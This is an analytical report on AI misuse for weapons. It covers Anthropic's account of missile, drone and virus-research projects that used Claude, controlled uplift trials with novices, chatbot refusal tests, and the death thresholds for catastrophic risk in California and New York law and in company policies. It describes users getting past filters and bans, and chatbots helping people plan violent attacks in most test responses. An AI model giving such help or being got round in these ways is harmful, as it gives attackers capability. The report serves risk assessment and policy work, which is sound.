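Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, concludes from the full set of cases that a few people can now carry out operations that once took large numbers of spies, engineers or hackers. The hacking cases may support that conclusion, but the weapons cases support a narrower one. In the four projects that involved weapons software, including the one in Yemen, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude apparently saved these users time and did some of the work of colleagues they would otherwise have needed, but the chapter describes no case in which it enabled an amateur to engineer missiles.

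The cases also show that a weapons project is hard to recognise from single requests. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone developers, but eight of those accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. The procurement manager's requests for price quotes and tender documents looked mundane individually. Investigators could see their purpose only by reading many requests together, which also means reading many innocent ones.

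### Research on viruses and toxins

The biology chapter describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research with both medical and military applications. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and says publishing them could put the scientists at risk.

| Activity | How serious Anthropic judged it | What followed |
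|---|---|---|
| Funding application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, at a military institute | Highly concerning | Filters blocked the requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days |
| Planning experiments on bird flu in mammals | Very concerning research, but Claude gave limited and mostly clerical help | Filters confined the user to older, weaker models |
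| Funding application for poxvirus research | Useful for weakening a virus, but also for the opposite | The user drafted the whole application with Claude in about an hour, and filters did not block it |
| Collecting and redesigning venom toxins | Could lead to painkillers or to harmful compounds | Anthropic banned the account for access from an unsupported region |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Medical aims, but the user asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague | Anthropic banned the accounts for the same reason |

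Anthropic thinks these cases show that researchers with links to hostile states routinely get around its access rules to do sensitive work, but it does not treat them as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. It searched 30 days of activity linked to such states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) overstates these findings. "Blocked" fits the first requests about the mosquito-borne virus, but the poxvirus and toxin work went ahead largely unhindered before the bans. Even in the virus case, the research continued after the platform's operator began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

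Anthropic says it built the biological filters to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to judge experts who work on new compounds. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to vetted users. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense interviewed by The New York Times, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers. But vetting can miss people who don't know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme that Anthropic cites as a historical example, believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have passed a check of their intentions.

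### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of what someone does with AI, but it does not define these terms exactly. In the chapter on hacking, speed is roughly how fast an operation moves, scale is how much it covers, and depth is how far the attackers' knowledge and access extend. Some of this can be measured. For example, one group of extortionists went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another took data belonging to roughly 200 organisations through one supplier.

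Weapons projects are harder to judge in this way. The Yemeni group probably gained speed by handing programming to Claude, scale by running several copies at once, and depth from specialist knowledge its members may have lacked. But Anthropic gives no estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. It places several projects on standard charts of engineering, targeting or intelligence work to show which stages involved Claude. These charts can show that a group used Claude for testing, for example, but not whether the tests would have gone worse without it.

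Anthropic defines uplift as a boost in capability, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which combines two different measures. The failed rocket test caused no reported injuries, so the uplift measured by harm is zero so far. The uplift in capability could be considerable, because the group may have learned enough to do better next time. Capability seems the better measure for weapons, since they can take years to develop before they hurt anyone.

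Separate evidence indicates that models have become better at this kind of work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview that models a year earlier would have been worse at improving the software of a drone or missile, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on the same day as the misuse report, describes the company's own tests, in which models managed some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. These results make the company's account of the Yemeni project more plausible, but they do not measure what that group gained.

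### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of the weapons chapter. They can't read the conversations, and Anthropic does not say how many of the Yemeni group's requests it blocked or answered. The company acknowledges that it had only a limited view of the Yemeni programme as a whole and could not verify the Russian drone developers' claims that they had state funding.

mbgsec (2025), a security blog, criticised Anthropic's report of November 2025, about a hacking campaign, for leaving out technical data that others could use to investigate. The September 2026 report does list web domains and other traces for some of its hacking and fraud cases, and Microsoft had already described one of the hacking methods in July. The weapons chapter has little of this kind, perhaps because details that would help investigators could also help weapons developers.

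Hardware is easier for several parties to examine. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered parts and public sources. AlTaher (2026) reports in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* that Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, documented more than 800 components from seizures in the Red Sea. If investigators recovered a guided rocket in Yemen with its software intact, and Anthropic allowed it, they could compare the code with the company's records.

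Anthropic's motives are mixed. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a report full of foiled plots advertises both its vigilance and the power of its models. But admitting that missile developers got past its safeguards is awkward for any company, which makes the basic facts more believable. The greater problem is that its investigators may have missed other misuse. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on another of the company's publications, says Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). The gap led Anthropic to revise its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

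### Where missiles belong

A list built around CBRN weapons may omit missiles with ordinary explosive warheads, even though such a missile can kill more people than some CBRN attacks. A missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children on 28 February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The anthrax attack of 2001 killed five people. The worst biological attack would be far deadlier than any single conventional missile, which is a reason to give biology more weight but doesn't justify ignoring missiles.

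Anthropic's safeguards used to follow the same division. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it focused its extra protections narrowly on CBRN weapons. Its misuse report now treats conventional weapons as a separate harm area, which covers firearms, missiles, armed drones, bombs and other munitions, and the systems that aim and control them. Anthropic has also launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

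There are sensible reasons to treat missiles separately from CBRN weapons. Many CBRN safeguards are meant to stop people with little training, whereas a long-range missile takes a team, a workshop and a lot of material. Guidance software also resembles the software in civilian drones, so a strict filter would hinder many harmless users. But the Yemeni case weakens the argument about materials, because the group already had rockets and used Claude for the programming, which is the kind of work AI models do best.

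Sorting weapons projects by warhead also works badly for software. Some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the guidance code may not show which one the developers intend to use. A company that checks only for CBRN weapons could miss either kind of project if the users mention only guidance.

A misuse report also leaves out harm from uses that the AI's developer permits, and the Minab strike may be an example. The Pentagon was using an AI platform that runs Claude in its campaign against Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, but that such use did not violate the company's policies because a human makes the final decision. If Claude did contribute, then an AI system helped cause the children's deaths, but its use would not count as misuse under Anthropic's rules.

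## Tests of how much AI helps people without expertise

In a controlled uplift study, similar people attempt the same task, some with an AI system and others with only ordinary internet access. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups. Criminal cases and company misuse reports can't provide this comparison because they don't show how the same attack would have gone without AI.

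Researchers usually assign participants to the groups at random. If people could choose, the most motivated might all pick the AI, and researchers could mistake the effect of participants' motivation for uplift from the AI.

Choosing the task is harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, a study of real weapons work could violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use "benign proxy tasks", which are harmless but call for similar skills.

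Most early studies tested written planning and information searches rather than practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) places two 2024 studies in this group, one by the research institute RAND and one by OpenAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier uplift studies found no effect or a small one, usually too small to distinguish from chance. The report adds that these studies had few participants, who may not have been typical, and that better models soon made the results outdated.

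### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, studied the question in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

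An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The internet-only group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the team blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read discussion forums but not post questions. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course in using language models.

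The AI group could switch freely between models from three companies:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4
- Google's Gemini 2.5 models
- OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and other GPT-4 models.

GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 was available for only the last few days. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested how useful they were rather than how well the companies' safeguards worked.

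Participants got safety training but no other instruction. They had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, and had to work out the rest, including which of the available materials they needed. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The team had registered its main outcome, success at all three "core" tasks, in advance, so it could not choose a more flattering one later.

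| Who succeeded | With AI | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| The easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| The easiest core task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | P = 0.025 |

The main result shows almost no difference in success rates with and without AI, but it depends on only nine people who finished. The interval is consistent with any effect between AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

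The team had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. A panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The tasks proved so hard that the trial lost most of its ability to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

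AI looks more useful on the easiest core task. The P-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. Only the comparison of regular attenders is significant by that standard. It deserves limited weight, because the team compared several tasks in two ways, and leaving out people who missed sessions can upset the balance that random assignment created. However, the AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

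After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 85 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which is a reason for caution, but it uses far more of the data than a comparison based only on the nine people who finished.

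The participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but these leads are not independent results, because the steps of a task follow one another and an early lead carries through to later steps. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranges from 81 to 96 per cent across the tasks. The benefit seems most likely to be modest, and a large one is hard to reconcile with the result on the core tasks.

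One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium whose members might welcome a finding of little uplift. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the advance registration and blind assessment make it difficult to bias the main result.

### Why strong models helped so little

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests use precise questions from experts, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

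The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. On one task that needed exact technical details, the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped them.

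Another possibility is that the participants used the models badly. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. But heavier users did not do better on the easiest core task, the only one with enough successes to check. More practice could still help if people learned to ask better questions.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI did better than those with only the internet and, on some tasks, better than experts. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding tasks.

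The two results are probably consistent. If a model can answer a question better than an expert, a novice who copies the answer will beat the expert too. Zhang and colleagues show that beginners can get expert-level answers from a model, which was not obvious given how much trouble people in the laboratory trial had. They do not show that beginners can apply those answers in physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a University of Virginia commentary from March 2026, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to base this kind of risk assessment on empirical evidence. That description fits the laboratory trial better, because Zhang and colleagues' study had ten participants, a small basis for conclusions about novices in general.

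### What the trial leaves out

Some things were easier for participants in the laboratory trial than they would be for an attacker. The team supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up their own laboratory.

Other conditions made the work harder. Participants couldn't study at home, ask a knowledgeable friend or continue after eight weeks, and a determined attacker could do all three. Participants were also new to using AI this way. The baseline may need to change too, because most people's ordinary internet access now includes AI summaries in search results. A future trial that compares a strong model with today's web would partly compare one AI with another.

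The trial's greatest limitation is the age of its models. Four major models came out while it was running, and all the models it tested are now well behind the best available. One co-author, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and proposes running such trials about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which the post compares to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

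The trial also measured how many novices could do this work without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Under these conditions, the figure was 6.6 per cent for the core tasks. This baseline will stay useful for longer than the estimate for those models. If a later group with a newer model reaches 20 per cent in a comparable trial, the baseline will make it much easier to judge how worrying that is.

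### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in February, shortly before the results of the laboratory trial. It firmly concludes that general-purpose AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, help users solve technical problems, and match or exceed experts on many relevant tests.

The report draws much less certain conclusions about what this means for actual risk, describing the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed". It contrasts earlier studies that found small or no effects with a newer one in which models without safeguards substantially helped with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Its source for the newer study is an Anthropic document about Claude Opus 4. The report adds that recent controlled studies and benchmarks suggest AI helps considerably more than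 the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed.

The laboratory trial was larger, and its main result suggests that AI helps less than that sentence implies. Both findings can be right if models are better at preparing someone for a task than at helping them complete it. But so few participants finished that the trial is too imprecise to overturn the earlier result.

The report also notes that evaluators have studied chemical risks less than biological ones. This gap matters for the more ordinary crimes in published risk lists, because poisoning a person generally takes much less laboratory skill than producing a virus. A small uplift for novices in a biology laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how much AI would help with chemical or household poisoning.

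Biological AI tools are a concern as well as chatbots. In one study that the report cites, researchers judged that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. In another, only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Using these tools once required training, but AI agents can now operate some of them for a user who describes the goal in ordinary language. The report says the effect on overall risk is unclear, particularly for novices as opposed to people with some expertise.

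### "Not ruled out" and "shown"

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three examples. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5, calling this a "precautionary approach" taken without "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning in its tests.

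None of these companies had shown that its model gave meaningful help. To show uplift, researchers need results that would be unlikely if the model made no difference, and to rule out a dangerous amount of uplift, they need results that would be unlikely if the model helped that much. Weak evidence can't do either, as in the laboratory trial, where the interval for the main outcome includes both no effect and a doubling of the success rate.

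It can still be sensible to act on a risk that nobody has demonstrated, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its new model, without filters, will contribute to an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $200 million. Filters that would halve the damage would reduce that loss by $100 million, so they are worth buying for $20 million, even though there is a 98 per cent chance that they will prove unnecessary.

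Companies also have reason to build filters before a trial finds serious uplift. Filters take months to build and test, as the post for METR points out, so a company that waits for the result will be late. An overly strict filter is also easier to correct than a missing one, because the company can loosen it later but can't undo an attack. Early use also gives developers a chance to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that the filters block.

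"We can't rule it out" is a workable standard only if the company decides beforehand how much uplift would be too much. No trial can exclude a tiny effect, so a company that took the phrase literally would never release a model without restrictions, and biologists would lose useful help for no good reason. The interval for the pooled results of the laboratory trial extends to 2.62, so the results would be reassuring for the models and conditions tested if the limit were a fivefold increase in success at a typical task, but not if it were a twofold increase.

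The true effect could still be larger than the upper end of such an interval. The researchers calculate that the chance of this is small, but their calculation assumes that their statistical model is roughly right. That uncertainty would be acceptable for most products, but whether it is acceptable for a weapon that could kill very many people depends on how many attackers there are and what other obstacles they face.

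### How often chatbots refuse

Uplift is a measure of how much a model could help an attacker, but the attacker also needs the model to comply with requests. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested this in November and December 2025 by posing as users with violent intentions. Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that researchers put 18 scenarios to 10 chatbots and analysed 720 responses. The scenarios covered attacks on schools, political figures and public places, and some of the invented users were minors.

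The chatbots gave practical assistance in 75.8 per cent of responses and directly refused in 18.9 per cent, according to AI Productivity's *Study*. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the requests. Only Claude also "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

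These are poor results, especially because the users had given signs of their intentions. Someone who says nothing suspicious would presumably be refused less often. But the test had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it can't measure uplift. Some of the assistance was information such as a campus map, which is usually easy to find. Providing a public map and solving a hard technical problem both count as assisting, although the second helps an attacker far more.

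Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The chatbots gave an average of about 72 responses each, which is enough to distinguish one that nearly always helps from one that mostly refuses, but not to rank chatbots with similar scores. The figures are also a year old. Meta, Google and OpenAI said they had made fixes or released newer models since the test.

In October 2026 the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a broader test of more than 130 models, three in five of which failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is demanding because each model received hundreds of requests. The three-in-five figure is the share of models that failed, not the share of answers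 that were dangerous, and it isn't comparable with CCDH's 75.8 per cent. A strict pass mark makes sense when one answer could be enough, but it can give the same result to a model that gave one dangerous answer and a model that answered every request.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that four of the most widely used chatbots produced feasible information that could help someone plan attacks, although the information was not new.

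### From better answers to more attacks

An attacker also needs the wish to kill, the materials and the practical skill, so these results alone are not enough to forecast more attacks.

Of these factors, the laboratory trial measured only skill. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack, that 1 in 100 of them can get what they need, and that 1 in 20 of those has the skill to use it. The expected number of attacks is 0.5. If AI makes people 1.4 times as likely to have the skill, the number rises to 0.7. If only 1 in 1,000 can get the materials, the same uplift raises the expected number from 0.05 to 0.07. Both are increases of 40 per cent, but AI adds only a tenth as many expected attacks when materials are harder to get.

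Governments can reduce the risk by controlling access to materials, without changing any AI model. For example, suppliers can screen orders for synthetic genetic material, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the possible defences. But the report warns that AI systems can also give guidance on getting around regulatory obstacles. If AI made materials easier to get as well as improving skill, the two effects would multiply.

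The drugged drinks and guns in the criminal cases took much less skill, so a chatbot had less to add. But someone using such weapons also faces fewer remaining obstacles if a chatbot does provide useful help, or if a conversation strengthens their wish to attack.

The wish to cause harm is usually the hardest part to study, and an uplift trial with paid volunteers can't measure it. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, describes a Christchurch Call Foundation test of how 11 chatbots respond to users with grievances and whether they might contribute to radicalisation. Such a test can identify worrying replies, but it is harder to find out how those replies affect real people, because no ethical researcher would randomly assign angry people to a chatbot that encourages them.

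These studies tested novices. An expert can spot a wrong answer, ask a sharper question and often already has access to a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has sped up trained researchers' work while helping beginners less. If they are right, AI could help novices only a little but help a few skilled people a lot, and those people would face fewer barriers to an attack. The co-author who wrote for METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score success at something new.

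## How many deaths count as catastrophic in laws and company policies

Under a California law from September 2025, an AI risk can count as catastrophic if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. OpenAI's main safety policy sets its threshold at thousands of people. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, the deadliest of the five attacks in which police found chatbot conversations, killed eight people. The threshold affects which dangers companies must plan for and which deaths they must report.

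### California's definition

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after the bill, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments.

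The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The second is more than $1 billion in damage to property. Either must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

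- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet the threshold. The law's definitions do not include "serious injury", which leaves some room for argument about incidents near the threshold.

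The list of conduct matters as much as the number of deaths. A bombing that killed 60 people with a chatbot's help would probably not count, although a nerve-agent attack with the same toll could. Explosives are not CBRN weapons, so the first item does not cover a chatbot that helps someone build a large truck bomb. The second item seems to be aimed at models that act on their own. A lawyer could argue that it also covers a chatbot that coaches a bomber while no employee is watching, because a human who did that might be guilty of murder as an accomplice. But that reading would make almost every chatbot answer unsupervised conduct and leave little purpose for the separate item on CBRN weapons.

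### Information that is already public

SB 53 also excludes some risks, including those from information a model gives out if people could already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a public source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). According to a California Legislature analysis, one set of amendments added this exemption, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

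The exclusion is based on uplift. If an attacker could have gotten the same help from a library book, the model added nothing, and it seems unfair to hold its developer responsible. Without a rule like this, cautious companies might also stop their chatbots from discussing ordinary chemistry.

Under SB 53, a risk is not catastrophic if the company can show that its model only repeated published information, however many people might die. This exclusion matters for explosives and poisons because so much about them has been in print for decades. Mining engineers need to know how explosives behave, and doctors need to know which doses of a medicine are dangerous. Most crimes with these materials fall outside the law's definition anyway, because they involve no CBRN weapon. The exclusion makes more difference for chemical weapons and toxins, which the definition covers and which also have a long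 published literature.

It is hard to say what "form" means in the phrase "substantially similar form". Suppose the facts behind a weapon are scattered across a dozen old papers, and a model picks out the relevant ones, puts them in order and corrects a user's mistake. Each sentence of its answer may have a public counterpart, but no public document resembles the whole answer. Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard is a reason to treat the answer as new, because selecting the relevant facts helps the attacker. The phrase seems to support this reading, since it refers to how the information is presented as well as to what it is. A company's lawyers would presumably prefer to compare each fact separately with public sources.

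Because of the phrase about foundation models, a rival's chatbot does not count as a public source under SB 53, so a company cannot excuse its own model by showing that others would have given the same answer. OpenAI makes this kind of argument in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, where it points out that the shooter said she would use another AI model. The law does not address the growing number of websites whose text came from a chatbot.

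The exclusion also covers only information, so a developer could not rely on it if its AI agent ordered materials or operated laboratory equipment.

### New York's version

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, set a higher threshold for "critical harm" of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, she had already negotiated changes with legislators, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so in early December 2026 the law is final but not yet in force.

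The replacement, in a New York State Senate bill, copies California's definition almost word for word, including the figure of 50, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusion for public information. New York moved to California's figure to make the two laws consistent, so their agreement is poor evidence that 50 is the right number.

New York requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

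New York also excludes falls in share value from the $1 billion. This is sensible, because a large company's market value can drop by more than that after bad news, even when nobody has been hurt.

### Two numbers at OpenAI

OpenAI uses two different thresholds. One appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, but leaves out the serious injuries that California counts. A chemical release that killed 10 people and blinded 60 would exceed California's threshold but not this one, although the word "including" leaves OpenAI free to treat such a release as severe.

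OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older and more important policy, counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's two thresholds for the same term can therefore differ by a factor of 40 or more in deaths and at least 100 in money. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because it uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. This explanation is reasonable, but it is odd that the document meant to go further has the higher threshold.

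The *Preparedness Framework* has more conditions than a number of deaths. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm
- OpenAI can measure the capability
- the harm would reach the severity threshold
- the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about with existing tools but without frontier AI
- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

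Biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI that improves itself meet these conditions. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in a second group that needs more research. Explosives and guns are in neither group.

The "net new" condition partly serves the same purpose as California's exclusion for public information, but it is more flexible. Bombings are an old crime, which counts against treating them as new. But OpenAI also considers who could cause the harm and at what cost, so a bomb that once took an expert to build could in principle qualify if a model allowed a beginner to build it.

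OpenAI's baseline is also fixed in time. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A moving baseline can hide gradual change. If each new model makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the last, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases the novice is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. California's rule partly avoids this problem because its baseline excludes what other foundation models can do, though the public sources it includes still change from year to year.

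OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would update the *Preparedness Framework*. The announcement came after its models broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security during training, and includes no new figure for deaths.

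### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic gave a similar range when it introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. Its examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. The policy has changed a good deal since. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. Like OpenAI, Anthropic covers its legal duties in other public documents, including a *Frontier Compliance Framework*.

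The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set its thresholds by what a model can do rather than by a number of deaths. xAI's 2025 framework used more than 100 deaths, the figure in the first version of New York's law.

The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters for a hypothetical nerve-agent attack that kills 60 people and injures nobody else.

| Law or policy | People | Would 60 deaths be enough? |
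|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version (2025) | 100 or more killed | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version (from January 2027) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Yes |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | More than 50 killed | Yes |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | No |
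| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands killed, as an example | No |
| xAI's framework (2025) | More than 100 killed | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | No number of deaths | Depends on the model's capabilities |

Even with a threshold in the thousands, OpenAI would not necessarily ignore a model that could help with a smaller attack. It tests for capabilities such as helping a novice make a nerve agent, which might also contribute to a much larger attack. But the threshold affects which scenarios the company starts from, and therefore which capabilities it tests for.

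### Which attacks the thresholds miss

All five attacks in which police found chatbot conversations fall below every threshold in the table. The Tumbler Ridge attack caused 35 deaths and serious injuries even if every injury is counted as serious, and the other four attacks each killed or injured between four and eight people. None is known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage.

Together, the five attacks killed 12 people and injured 47. If at least 39 of the injuries were serious, the casualties would exceed California's threshold, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and the law does not cover the kinds of weapons used. Even a mass shooting with 100 deaths would probably fall outside SB 53 if the model only advised the gunman.

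CBRN attacks can also fall below the thresholds. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed or infected 22 people. If a model gave expert-level help with a similar attack today, California would treat the attack as catastrophic only if property damage, such as contaminated buildings, exceeded $1 billion.

Some deadlier events fall outside the state laws for other reasons. The death toll from the missile strike on the school in Minab exceeded both states' thresholds and xAI's. But even if Claude contributed, neither state law would cover the strike, because the weapon was conventional and both laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government. The developers of the missile project in Yemen could one day kill hundreds of people with guidance software that Claude helped write, but the conduct listed in the state laws does not include using a conventional missile under human control. Missiles are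 not among the four risk categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework* either.

The thresholds apply to risks, not past events, so an attack that kills nobody can still reveal a catastrophic risk. A failed attempt to release a nerve agent in a crowded station would do so. At least for CBRN weapons, the thresholds therefore cover more than the death tolls suggest. They still exclude attacks with guns and ordinary bombs, because even a deadlier version would not involve the kind of conduct that counts.

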